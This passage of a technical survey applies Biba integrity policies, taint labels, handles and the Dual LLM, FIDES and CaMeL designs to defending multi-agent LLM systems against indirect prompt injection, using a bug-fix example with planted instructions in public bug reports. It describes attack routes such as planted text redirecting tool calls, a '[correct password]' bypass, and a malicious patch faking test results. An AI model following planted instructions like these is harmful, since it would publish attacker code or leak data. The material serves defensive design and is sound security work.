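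A language model can't validate W's report in this sense, because nobody can fully specify a correct answer to "which bug is most urgent?" and nobody has proved how O will behave when it reads one. O also has to observe the report before it can assess it, whereas the kernel's checking code treats an argument as data throughout. Text that can influence O's next action can therefore also influence O's verdict on whether the text is safe.

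Dongol gives an example from Tensor Trust, a game in which each player guards an account with a prompt containing a secret access code. The model decides whether a visitor has given the right code. In 43 accounts with 36 different codes, the model accepted the real code and refused a wrong guess, but it also let in a visitor who typed only "[correct password]". Ordinary software that compared the input with the code would have refused that visitor every time. Dongol picked these accounts because the trick worked on them, and replayed answers recorded during the game, so the result doesn't show how often a current model would make the same error.

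For low-stakes work, a developer might reasonably accept a newer model's good record against known attacks instead of verification. But such a record is much weaker than the proof the ring policy requires.

Ordinary code around O could take over part of the duty by checking that W's answer is the number of one of the 40 open bugs and discarding anything else. An attacker could then only steer O to the wrong bug. Narisetty and colleagues conclude more generally that a deterministic mechanism around the model has to provide any enforcement the model can't. With such a check, the system may come close to satisfying the ring policy for narrow questions, but because of the surrounding program rather than O.

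### What happened when operating systems tried these policies

LOMAC brought the low-water mark policy to Linux. In *LOMAC*, Fraser (2001) wanted mandatory protection that ordinary users would accept, so it had to run on standard systems with existing programs, need no local configuration and go mostly unnoticed. In *LWM*, an earlier message to the developers of a FreeBSD security project, Fraser (2000) explained that the choice of policy put compatibility first and quality of protection second.

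LOMAC has two integrity levels. System programs and configuration files are high, while users' files, downloads and the network are low. When a high process reads a low file or receives anything from the network, LOMAC permanently demotes the process to low, so it can no longer change high files. This applies even to processes with full administrator rights. Fraser says that LOMAC can't distinguish a program that has read bad data and still works properly from one that an attacker has taken over, so it demotes both.

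LOMAC met its aim of going unnoticed by users fairly well. Fraser once reinstalled it on the chief scientist's workstation without telling anyone, and nobody noticed for 11 days, although the machine was only lightly used. Building the Linux kernel took 3.1% longer with LOMAC running, and the worst slowdown in tests of single operations was 16.4%.

LOMAC's compatibility came from a short list of trusted programs that Fraser exempted from demotion. Some programs have to carry information from low to high. The system logger writes messages from ordinary programs into a protected log, and a network set-up program changes protected settings on instructions from a remote server. Demotion would have broken both. Fraser also listed the remote login service, because administrators needed it, and a special copying tool for moving downloaded software into the protected area, presumably after someone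 had checked it. If an attacker took over one of these programs while it was running at the high level, LOMAC wouldn't stop it from damaging the protected files.

LOMAC could run unnoticed because most programs on a Linux machine don't need to both read from the network and change system files. O has to do both, so on Fraser's system it would belong on the trusted list, which amounts to giving it the ring policy. Trusting O is a much bigger step than trusting the logger, because O acts on what it reads, while the logger only copies messages into a file.

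Programs could also get around LOMAC by changing a file through memory instead of the usual write operation. Temporary files could exist only at the low level, so some common programs, including a compiler, couldn't run at the high level. A version with three levels protected more of the system, but users had to choose between separate text editors for files at different levels. Fraser left that version out of the 2001 release.

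Early versions of LOMAC also had the problem Biba had predicted, now known as self-revocation. Fraser often saw it when running a standard command that lists processes and pipes the list to a second program for display. The first program read low data, fell to low, and could no longer write to the high pipe, so the second program displayed nothing, with no hint of the reason. The same thing happens to O when it reads W's report and then can't start T.

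Fraser's first remedy treated all the programs in one command as a single subject, so their integrity levels dropped together and they could still communicate. It worked for commands that users typed but caused trouble with some scheduled jobs. In the software company's case, it would lower O, T and W together. O could then get its fix tested, though it still couldn't publish.

*Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, describes a system that tracks the actual flows of information between programs and looks for reads that would later cause a program to fail. In those cases, it refuses to open the low-integrity file instead of allowing the read and blocking a later write. Programs usually handle a failed open better than a sudden loss of rights in the middle of their work. The accompanying paper, *Towards more usable information flow policies*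 (2014), reports an overhead of a few percentage points.

A monitor built this way could refuse to let O open W's report while O had an unfinished release open for writing. O would keep its level and could finish the release, but it could not base the release on the report. Removing self-revocation therefore makes the failure easier to handle, but the manager's task would still be impossible.

FreeBSD adopted LOMAC as an optional module in version 5.0. According to FreeBSD's *mac_lomac* (2012), levels run from 0 to 65,535, and a process that reads an object at a lower level drops to that level. Depending on the system's settings, the module can also revoke a process's access to shared memory that it opened before its level dropped, which addresses one of the gaps in the Linux version. This version also allows exceptions, through a special label, "equal", that exempts a subject or object from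 the policy.

### Which of Biba's rules Windows enforces

Since Vista, Windows has given every process and protected object an integrity level. A standard user's programs normally run at medium, administrators' tasks at high and system services at system. A few programs, such as Internet Explorer in its protected mode, run at low. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* and *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* make clear that the mechanism only partly resembles Biba.

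| Biba's rule | In Windows |
|---|---|
| No write up (A3.4) | enforced by default |
| No invoking up (A3.5) | no general rule; an optional setting can stop lower processes from launching certain components |
| No read down (A3.6) | not enforced |
| Reading lowers the reader (A3.1) | not enforced |

The Windows integrity mechanism is close to the ring policy. Microsoft assumes that programs handling untrusted data either run at a low level or verify the data before using it, and states that Windows enforces neither. Windows resembles the low-water mark policy only when a process starts. According to Microsoft, the new process takes the lower of its parent's level and the program file's level. In Biba's terms, running a program means observing its instructions, so this applies A3.1 once, at startup.

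Microsoft rejected a full low-water mark because of files that a process already has open. Windows checks a process's rights when the process opens an object. If a high-integrity process opened several protected files and then read low-integrity data, the process would drop to low integrity. Closing the files would disrupt the program, but leaving them open would let other low-integrity processes tamper with this one and reach the protected files through it.

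Fraser explains that LOMAC mostly avoided this difficulty by comparing levels at every read and write. A monitor that checks each tool call an agent makes can do the same, but only for actions that pass through it one at a time. If O logs in to the release server at level 2 and then reads W's report, the open session is like one of Microsoft's open files. O could still publish through it unless the monitor closed the session or checked every command O sent.

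## Labels that follow data between agents

The low-water mark policy lowers all of O when O reads one untrusted thing. Taint tracking attaches the integrity level to the data instead. Each value carries a taint label, and any value y that depends on x₁, …, xₙ takes the lowest label among them:

*il*(y) = min(*il*(x₁), …, *il*(xₙ))

An ordinary program can therefore handle untrusted data while keeping the rest of its work trusted. Suppose the software company's release script reads a version number from a level 2 file and a bug title from W's report. Under the low-water mark policy, reading the title lowers the whole script to level 0. With taint tracking, only the title and whatever the script computes from it are at level 0. The script can still publish under the right version number, as long as it keeps the title out of the release.

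### A labelled agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, added taint labels to the ordinary agent loop. They work at Microsoft and call their system FIDES. They put untrusted data at the top of their ordering, the reverse of Biba's, so where they take the higher of two labels, Biba's order takes the lower. In Biba's order, the loop works like this:

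1. The developer's instructions and the user's request start as trusted.
2. When a tool returns a result, the program gives it the lowest label among the call, its arguments and everything the tool may have read. Anything the tool may have written gets the same label.
3. The program adds the result to the context. If the result has a lower label than the context, the context label falls to match.
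4. The model's next output depends on the whole context, so it gets the context label.
5. If the output is a tool call, the program checks it against the policy before running it. A consequential action goes ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Otherwise the loop stops.

For the manager's request, this gives the same result as the low-water mark policy: O can't publish after reading W's report.

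The bug reports, W's report and T's log each keep their own labels, so the code around O's model can treat them differently. Tools usually return structured data, and FIDES can also label each field separately. The bug tracker assigns a report's number and date, while a stranger writes its title and text, so the number and date could have a higher integrity level.

Labels can also hold more than a level. Costa and colleagues describe one that lists everyone who may have written to the data. Combining two values joins their lists. After a bad release, the company could use such a label to see whom to suspect, although for a public bug report the list would be "anyone".

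### Why a model is hard to track through

Step 4 is crude because it marks the output with the lowest label in the context, even if the untrusted text had no effect on the output. In ordinary software, a tracker can follow each value through memory from one instruction to the next. It cannot do this in a language model, where planted text can keep its meaning after being reworded or influence an action without appearing in it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which a planted search result contains a statement that all findings must go to an outside address first, and the agent calls a different tool from the one it would have used.

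*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label propagation through language models an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that a model's output depends on every input. This leads to label creep, in which repeated mixing gradually lowers everything in a system to the lowest level. For example, when O reads W's report, O's notes fall to level 0. T then reads those notes, and soon nothing the agents produce can go into a release.

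A mathematical result helps explain why nobody has found a precise rule. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text at one position can influence another only through attention, the weights that set how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, text that receives no attention has no influence. But a model gives every piece of text at least a little attention, and the paper also proves that a piece with very little can still decide the output. So a low attention score can't show that a label is safe to remove.

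The crude rule may be less wasteful than it sounds, at least for simple programs. Xu and colleagues examined model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that only 12–14% of the inputs had no effect on the output. But developers had written those prompts to use their inputs, while an orchestrator's context also accumulates old results that no longer matter, so the waste there is probably greater.

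Careful system design reduces label creep but doesn't eliminate it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how labels spread in agent systems with different structures. System size and tool allocation made a substantial difference, but every design still lost some usefulness.

### Finer tracking and what it gives up

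One way to avoid marking everything is to test whether the model needed the untrusted text. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first run the model as usual. They then measure how likely the same answer would have been without the untrusted documents. Their measure is perplexity, which is higher the more a text surprises the model. For an answer y of n tokens and a context C:

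perplexity(y | C) = (∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | C, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))^(−1/n)

If leaving out the untrusted documents raises the perplexity by no more than a tolerance λ, the system runs the model again without them and returns the new answer with the higher label. The method removes all documents below a given level together, so with two levels it needs one test, rather than the exponentially many needed to test every subset of documents.

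The second run is essential because perplexity averages over the whole answer. Suppose O writes a fix of 500 tokens, and one of them, the start of the malicious package's name, is 500 times less likely without W's report. Leaving out the report multiplies the perplexity by 500^(1/500), an increase of about 1.25%. A system that kept the original fix and only raised its label could let the attacker's package through as trusted. In the second run, the model writes the fix again without the report, so it doesn't see the attacker's text.

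The method therefore gives up little safety if the original labels are right. Untrusted text can still affect whether the test succeeds, and therefore which of two answers is returned. The method can also miss a better label, because its search assumes that extra documents never make an answer less likely. Missing a better label makes the system less convenient but not less safe. In more than 85% of cases in agent conversations, Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a less restrictive label than a baseline in which the model itself judged the label.

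The method doesn't help with the manager's request, because O can't choose a bug without W's report. But if O read the report in the morning and got an unrelated request in the afternoon, the method could restore a label that reading the report had needlessly lowered.

Xu and colleagues avoid the second run by training a classifier to predict, from a model's attention, which inputs influenced an output. They set it to miss about 1% of real influences. At that setting, it removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, and took 0.12–0.20 seconds per call. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the label creep and let no attack through.

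This method doesn't provide certainty, because the 1% is an average and holds only if new calls resemble the ones that Xu and colleagues used to set the threshold. Someone who can file any number of bug reports may be able to search for a wording that the classifier misses.

Xu and colleagues also found weaknesses in other ways of measuring influence. *GIF* (2026) measures how much small changes to a piece of input shift the model's output, but that shift almost vanishes when the model is confident. If O is 99.9% sure that bug 17 is the most urgent, small changes to W's report hardly affect the output, even if the report is the only reason for O's choice. Removing one input at a time fails if an attacker plants the same sentence in two bug reports, because removing either one changes nothing. Siddiqui and colleagues' method avoids this problem by removing all the untrusted documents at once.

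NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, analyzes an agent's log after the run instead of trying to prevent actions during it. It tries to establish which untrusted source influenced which sensitive action. It first checks the action for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it prompts a model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action with something neutral in place of the source.

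To test this, Cai, Wen and Tang built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text influences a sensitive action. Many of the others also contain an untrusted source and a sensitive action, but the source doesn't influence the action. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, and FIDES was the comparison.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
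|---|---|---|
| Influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES. Most of its false alarms follow from its purpose, since a rule that must never miss an influence has to treat every path from source to action as an influence. Its 92 misses are more surprising, because such a rule shouldn't miss any. Forty of them come from four frameworks in which FIDES raised no alarms, and it missed 25 of the 30 influences that crossed sessions or agents. These misses seem to come from missing or lost labels rather than from a fault in the rule for combining labels.

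NeuroTaint's 13 misses were all in scenarios not designed to evade it. Ten involved repeated rewording, delayed reuse or similar cases where little of the source's signal survived. Little also survives when W summarises a bug report and O acts on the summary. NeuroTaint is probably useful for finding out afterwards which releases to inspect, which is what Biba intended corruption levels to do.

### Who labels W's report

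The program that runs W should label W's report, because it can track what W reads. W's context starts at level 2, with O's question. It falls to level 0 when W opens the first public bug report, so W's report gets level 0. O's context keeps its label until the program delivers W's report. The separate branches in Kravchenko and colleagues' system work this way, although they all share one event log.

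The program can't let W set the label, just as it can't trust a subagent's description of itself. A bug report could contain the line "integrity: trusted", and W might copy it. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels and the code that handles them among the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure. The program could safely accept a label from W that is lower than the one it worked out itself, but not a higher one.

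Using a model to assign the labels is risky, even if it is a separate model. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) carries labels along every message and delegation between agents, and no explanation from a model can remove one. But the first labels come partly from a model's reading of the request. SafeFlow deals mainly with harmful requests that a planner splits into innocent-looking subtasks. On four benchmarks, it cut the average success rate of such attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%, but the rate rose to between 19.1% and 32.3% when attackers disguised their requests. Some of those failures probably began when the model failed to assign a label.

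An item's origin is harder to disguise than its meaning. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes an early design of this kind, which trusts tool descriptions and configurations but treats outside sources as untrusted unless someone in the system vouches for them. The company could do the same by assigning level 0 to everything from the public bug tracker, whatever it contains.

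A report with no label should count as level 0. Siddiqui and colleagues likewise suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label. Otherwise an attacker only has to find a route that the developers forgot. But a single unlabelled tool can then lower the level of everything that depends on it, which makes it hard to introduce labels gradually. Kravchenko and colleagues reduce this problem by recording which sources still lack a label. In their system, any check that passes while labels are missing would also pass once they were added, so developers can label their tools one at a time.

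### Files and memory that outlast a session

A shared file that W has written to is still at level 0 as a whole, but the program can give T's entries their own, higher label. The program has to keep these labels where W can't edit them.

Labels that exist only in a running program disappear when the session ends. In one TaintBench scenario, an agent stores an outside document in its memory and uses it in a report days later. Without saved labels, nothing in the second session shows that the document came from outside. NeuroTaint saves the labels next to the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves it.

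*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents an agent built for this situation. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. For each request, a planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The planner can see that the agent has stored an invoice, what kind of data it contains and which request produced it, but not the contents.

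Ordinary code then uses Biba's order to work out the label of every step in the plan. A stored value keeps its original label when it is retrieved. A summary of untrusted text is still untrusted, and a step that depends on a condition can have no higher integrity than the data in that condition. The code rejects the whole plan if untrusted data would reach an action that requires trusted data. If the manager asked O on Tuesday to release a fix for "the bug we picked yesterday", SPA would retrieve W's choice at level 0 and refuse to publish.

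To test this, Girrens and Wang turned the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo into conversations of two to five requests, with the attack in place from the start. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs with the label checks and 0.3% without them. Nearly all the protection therefore came from planning before reading anything, and the experiment provides little evidence about the value of stored labels. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it is only a weak test of delayed attacks. When there was no attack, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate tasks pass outside data to important actions.

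Many memory systems store separate claims taken from a text instead of the text itself. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) labels each claim by how it arrived, for example from the user or from an outside document. When a model extracts a claim, the claim gets the lowest authority of any text in the model's context at the time. The same rule applies to the agent's own answers when they are saved to memory. The rule is meant to prevent "authority laundering", in which a web page's statement that a product has approval comes back weeks later as the user's own decision.

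Li and colleagues let an agent report a low-authority claim, such as one from a web page, but not treat it as the user's preference or permission. With this rule, attacks on four models succeeded in 1.5–6.2% of cases, compared with 10.9–49.8% without a defence, and the agents recalled 83.1–86.3% of what users had asked them to remember. With TMA-NM, a stricter defence in the same test, fewer attacks succeeded on three of the four models, but the agents recalled less than 10%. So it seems worth letting a label restrict how an agent uses a memory instead of hiding the memory.

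### Labels in Microsoft's and GitHub's software

By June 2026, developers could try several experimental versions of these labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains how to send them over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Microsoft puts the labels in the metadata field of MCP messages, where they can apply to a whole message or to single parts of it. Software that doesn't support labels can ignore the field. Someone who writes a bug report controls its text but not this metadata, so writing "trusted" in the text doesn't change the label.

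GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents read code and bug reports on GitHub, can add such labels if the developer turns them on. It marks files and bug reports from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted, though a repository's visibility is only a rough guide to who could have written its contents. The company's public bug reports would correctly count as untrusted. But its source code, if kept in a public repository, would also count as untrusted even though only staff can change it, and a customer's email pasted into a private repository would count as trusted. The server also has only two levels, so it has no equivalent of T's level 1.

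GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental setting called FIDES_IFC. With it on, the agent keeps a context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to each tool call. The setting enforced policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server and didn't yet support other MCP servers, so an orchestrator that also read web pages through another server would have been only partly protected.

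Microsoft released a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't provide them. For each new server, every tool needs a description of its output, a function that works out its labels and a policy. It takes less work to use the hints that MCP tools can already provide, for example by treating all of a tool's results as untrusted if it has access to the open internet.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a module based on FIDES. Microsoft's documentation described the module as experimental and available only in Python. With it, a developer can mark a tool so that it won't run in an untrusted context. In the documentation's example, an agent that has read a stranger's bug report can't write to the project's files without a person's approval. The company could mark its publishing tool the same way.

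The documentation gives two fallbacks for a tool result without a label: treat it as untrusted, or give it the lowest label among the tool's inputs. The second suits a tool that only transforms what it receives. If the company set up W as a tool, this fallback would wrongly label W's answer as trusted, because O's question is trusted but the answer depends on 40 public bug reports. The company should therefore declare everything W returns to be untrusted.

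Like the basic FIDES loop, the module treats the rest of a run as untrusted once an untrusted result enters the context. By default, it keeps untrusted results out of the main model's context to avoid this.

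## Handling a report without reading it

O can use W's report without reading it. The program around O can store the report and put only a handle into O's context, which is a variable name, such as report_1, that stands for the stored data. O can then tell the program to give report_1 to another subagent. Several agent designs work this way, and whether they satisfy Biba's policies depends on what counts as reading.

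### Holding data without observing it

By MITRE's definition, O observes the report only if testing it leads O into one state rather than another. Suppose O's context contains only the manager's request and the line "W has finished; its report is report_1". Swapping the report for a different one would change neither O's context nor the probabilities of its next output, so O hasn't observed the report. The strict ban on reading down therefore doesn't apply, and O stays at level 2 under the low-water mark policy.

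This argument holds only if nothing else in O's context varies with the report. If W could name its own report, for example, an attacker could put an instruction in the name. MITRE dealt with a similar problem for files by requiring a file's full name to have at least the integrity level of the file, because changing the name can lead users to different contents. A handle needs a stronger rule because O reads the name at level 2, so the program should generate the name itself. In Costa and colleagues' examples for FIDES, a name consists of the tool, a running number and the field, as in "#read_emails_0.subject".

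A hijacked subagent could also pass information to the orchestrator by choosing when to fail. Girrens and Wang prevent this in SPA, whose planning model finishes before any tool runs. The model gets no feedback on whether a step failed or why the checker rejected its plan, so it also can't correct an honest mistake.

Girrens and Wang also point out that tool names and descriptions are usually in the planner's context before any tool runs. If an outsider wrote them, O has read down before it gets its first handle. SPA has an optional mode in which the model plans with imaginary tools that it derives from the request alone. The program then matches these to installed tools and stops if it finds no match.

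Handles would also create a loophole if the monitor checked only O's level. O may write to the release branch, so under A3.7 it could order the program to copy report_1 there. The attacker's text would then reach a level 2 object without O reading it. Biba's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers transfer paths on which each subject observes what it passes on, and O doesn't observe the report. But the program's state depends on the text it copies, so by MITRE's definition the program does observe the report. For that copy it should count as a level 0 subject, which can't write to the branch. In practice, the stored report keeps its taint label, and the program compares the label with the destination's level whenever O uses the handle.

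### A model that plans and a model that reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the design on which FIDES and several other systems build. It has a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores the results. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together as follows:

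1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

The privileged model receives only two handles, one for the email and one for its summary. The summary needs its own handle because it may repeat an instruction planted in the email. Willison makes an exception for an answer from a fixed set of categories, which the privileged model can read directly because the controller can check that the answer belongs to the set.

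Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant much more complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't protect the person who reads the summary, because an email could make the quarantined model write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a further flaw, which Willison acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes. But the quarantined model takes the address from the notes, and an attacker who can write to them can make it return the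 attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues' own system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. Before any tool runs, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. If the user asks for Bob's address to be found in the last email and a reminder sent to him, the program fetches the email, has a quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records that the address came from the email. Its rule for sending requires a recipient who is trusted under the user's policies. If the address isn't already trusted, CaMeL can ask the user.

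CaMeL's tags record where a value came from and who may read it, and each tool has its own policy for using these tags. According to Girrens and Wang, such policies can express conditions that a simple ranking of levels can't, but the protection depends on people writing every policy correctly.

### Hiding only what would lower the context

The Dual LLM pattern hides all untrusted content from the privileged model, whatever the state of its context. FIDES hides only the parts of a result that would lower the context label. Costa and colleagues add two steps to the basic loop:

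- **Hide.** When a tool returns a result, the program goes through it part by part. Any part whose label is at least as high as the context label stays visible. The program stores any other part with its label and puts a new handle in its place.
- **Expand.** When the model uses a handle as an argument in a tool call, the program replaces it with the stored content just before the policy check. The check can then use one label for the decision to call the tool and another for each argument.

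If O listed the 40 bugs itself, it could see each bug's number and date, with handles in place of the titles and descriptions. But the program would have to hide the bug number in W's report, because W picked that number after reading what strangers wrote.

A FIDES agent can also ask to read the content behind a handle. The content then enters the agent's context and lowers the context label. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an agent on top of FIDES that must justify reading hidden content before it does so and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards. If reading the content lowers the context label, their program also reveals everything else it has hidden, because hiding the rest no longer preserves any permissions.

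Costa and colleagues tested hiding tool results without any policy checks, using GPT-4o. Excluding cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES, which could look at the hidden results, and none against an agent that couldn't. This fits the argument from MITRE's definition, since the attacks failed when the planning model couldn't observe the planted text.

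The visible parts can still influence the agent. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's subject line but showed amounts and dates. The model classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject line. This broke no policy because Costa and colleagues had labelled a field untrusted only if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the amount was labelled trusted. In a real bank account that label would be too high, because a stranger who can send the user a payment also chooses its amount.

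### Subagents that keep their tools

A quarantined model can't do all of W's work, because W has to search for pages and decide which one to open next. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) lets a subagent keep its tools and restricts it through its label instead. The paper's agents act by writing short Haskell programs, and a type checker examines each program before it runs. For integrity, Zhou and colleagues apply the low-water mark, citing Biba (1977). They use an existing library called LIO, which gives every running computation a current label.

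LIO also has a function that runs one piece of work in isolation. If O used it to start W, the following would happen:

1. W starts with O's current label, unless O has given it stricter limits.
2. W opens a public bug report and falls to level 0. It can still use any tool that level 0 permits, such as opening another page.
3. W finishes, and the program returns its report to O as a sealed value with a level 0 label.
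4. O stays at level 2. It can pass the sealed report to a tool that accepts such values, or open it and fall to level 0.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a direct message. A subagent reads untrusted data and writes the message. The parent passes it unread to the sending tool, which accepts a recipient and a sealed message and applies a policy to both.

Letting W keep its tools is safe only if every tool with important effects checks the label. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a set of chat tasks. The models resisted all the attacks in ordinary runs, even without policies, so the researchers simulated a successful hijacking. Whenever a subagent received planted text, they removed its real task and left only that text, so that it would follow the attacker's instructions. All 735 attacks on each of four models failed with the policies on, while up to 42% succeeded without them, depending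 on the model. This is better evidence for the design than an ordinary benchmark score, because the protection didn't depend on the subagent recognising the attack.

Isolation is also possible with a single model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language in which a program can temporarily copy a conversation, clear it and attach labels to values. O's program could copy O's conversation, have the model read the bug reports in the copy, and then discard the copy. The answer would have a level 0 label, and the original conversation would never contain the reports. The program could also clear the copy first, so that the model reading the reports didn't know O's plans.

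### The bug fix by handle

Suppose the software company adds a subagent F, which writes patches. O can now work through most of the manager's request without reading anything below level 2.

| Step | O's level | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| O reads the manager's request | 2 | none |
| O asks W for the most urgent bug; the program stores report_1 | 2 | 0 |
| O passes report_1 to F; the program stores patch_1 | 2 | 0 |
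| O passes patch_1 to T; the program stores result_1 | 2 | 0 |
| O tries to publish patch_1 | 2 | refused: the release branch requires level 2 |

O's choice of steps stays at level 2 because O's context contains only the manager's request and the program's own messages. The planted sentence can't make O call a different tool, but it does reach F, which may add the attacker's package to the patch. The patch is at level 0 because F read a level 0 report, even if F ignored the planted sentence and fixed the bug correctly. T normally works at level 1, but its result is also at level 0 because T has to run the patch, and a malicious patch could print "all tests passed".

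So the patch can't enter the release branch as it stands. O could hold it on a separate level 0 branch until someone with the authority to raise its level has reviewed it.

O is still better off than under the low-water mark policy alone, because it keeps the right to publish other things. If the manager wants a finished release published and the open bugs ranked, O no longer has to publish first, because it can pass on W's ranking without reading it.

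### Choosing an action and supplying its arguments

An attacker can influence which tool an agent calls or what goes into the call. Kim and colleagues call the first an unsafe control flow and the second an unsafe data flow, and they give an example of each in which the planted data contains no command. In the first example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and a fake guide determines which commands the agent runs. In the second, a user asks for an email summarising the news, and a false story or a phishing link ends up in the email. Handles keep untrusted data out of the choice of tool, but they can still carry it into a call's arguments.

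A policy can therefore set separate requirements for the two. Kolluri and colleagues give a label to the decision to call a tool f and to each of its arguments a₁, …, aₙ. In Biba's order, the policy sets a required level r for the decision and rᵢ for each argument, and allows the call only if

r ≤ *il*(f) and rᵢ ≤ *il*(aᵢ) for every i.

Here *il*(f) is the context label when the model chose the call. A policy that checks only the action sets every rᵢ to 0. The table compares three policies for messages that O might decide to send while its context is at level 2.

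| Message | Checks the action only | Checks the action and all arguments | Checks the action and the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the manager: "The release is out" | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| To the manager, with report_1 as the body | allowed | refused | allowed |
| To an address that W took from a bug report, with O's own text | allowed | refused | refused |

Checking only the action lets an attacker choose where O's message goes, the flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in the Dual LLM pattern. Checking all the arguments prevents this but also stops O from sending the manager a report the manager asked for. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring the call and recipient to be trusted while allowing an untrusted message body.

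Biba's rules help explain why the body can have a lower level than the recipient. Sending a message modifies the recipient's inbox. If strangers can write to that inbox, it is a level 0 object, so level 0 text may enter it. By the same reasoning, a patch for the release branch must be at level 2, because the branch is. The address determines which object O modifies, so it is part of the choice of action. But the manager will probably trust a message from O more than one from a stranger, so the program should mark the part that came from W.

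Some published results depend on the weaker check. In their benchmark tests, Costa and colleagues used policies that didn't require trusted arguments, and they didn't count an attack as successful if it only changed text. That exclusion is reasonable for a chat message, but the software company's product is text, and the attacker wants to change it. Girrens and Wang report a similar gap in f-secure, an earlier design that keeps untrusted results away from the planner but doesn't check the integrity of the arguments in every tool call.

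### When O has to know what the report says

Handles are enough only if O can choose its steps without knowing what the data says. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent. Let d be one possible state of all the data that the tools can read, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would solve the task in that state. Each sequence consists of tool calls and a final response. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

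⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d.

If no single sequence works in every state, the task is data dependent. "Send me a summary of the 40 bug reports" is data independent, because O can ask W for a summary and send the handle, whatever the reports contain. "Withdraw the current release if any report describes data loss" is data dependent because the right action depends on the reports' contents.

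The manager's original request is also data dependent. O can start W, F and T in the same order whichever bug W picks, but it should publish only if the tests pass. So even if someone reviewed the patch and raised its level, O would still need to learn T's result.

Writing the condition into a plan beforehand doesn't solve this. O could write a program that publishes the patch if result_1 is "passed", and O would never read the result. But the decision to publish would take its level from the condition, as in SPA, so it would be at level 0 and fail the check on the action.

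If O reads the result, it falls to level 0 and can't publish. It can instead start a subagent that reads the result and acts on it at level 0, which is enough to comment on a bug page but not to withdraw a release. A quarantined model could also reduce the result to a yes or no, which would limit what an attacker could tell O but wouldn't by itself make the answer trustworthy.

How often this happens depends on the work. Costa and colleagues classified the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and found that 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks were data dependent, compared with about 44% in banking and 43% in chat. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark in which every task is data independent. A design that relies on handles will therefore look much more capable on some benchmarks than on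 others. Programming is probably closer to the banking tasks, because a programmer's next step often depends on the last error message or test result.

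## Raising the integrity of a subagent's report

Handles let O organise the whole bug fix without reading W's report, but they leave the patch at level 0, and the release branch accepts only level 2. To publish the patch, the company needs endorsement, which means deliberately raising the integrity level of some data under a policy that the operator has approved. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it, which Biba's theorems rule out. So in a system with endorsement, things at level 0 can affect things at level 2, but only through a few places that someone has chosen and examined.

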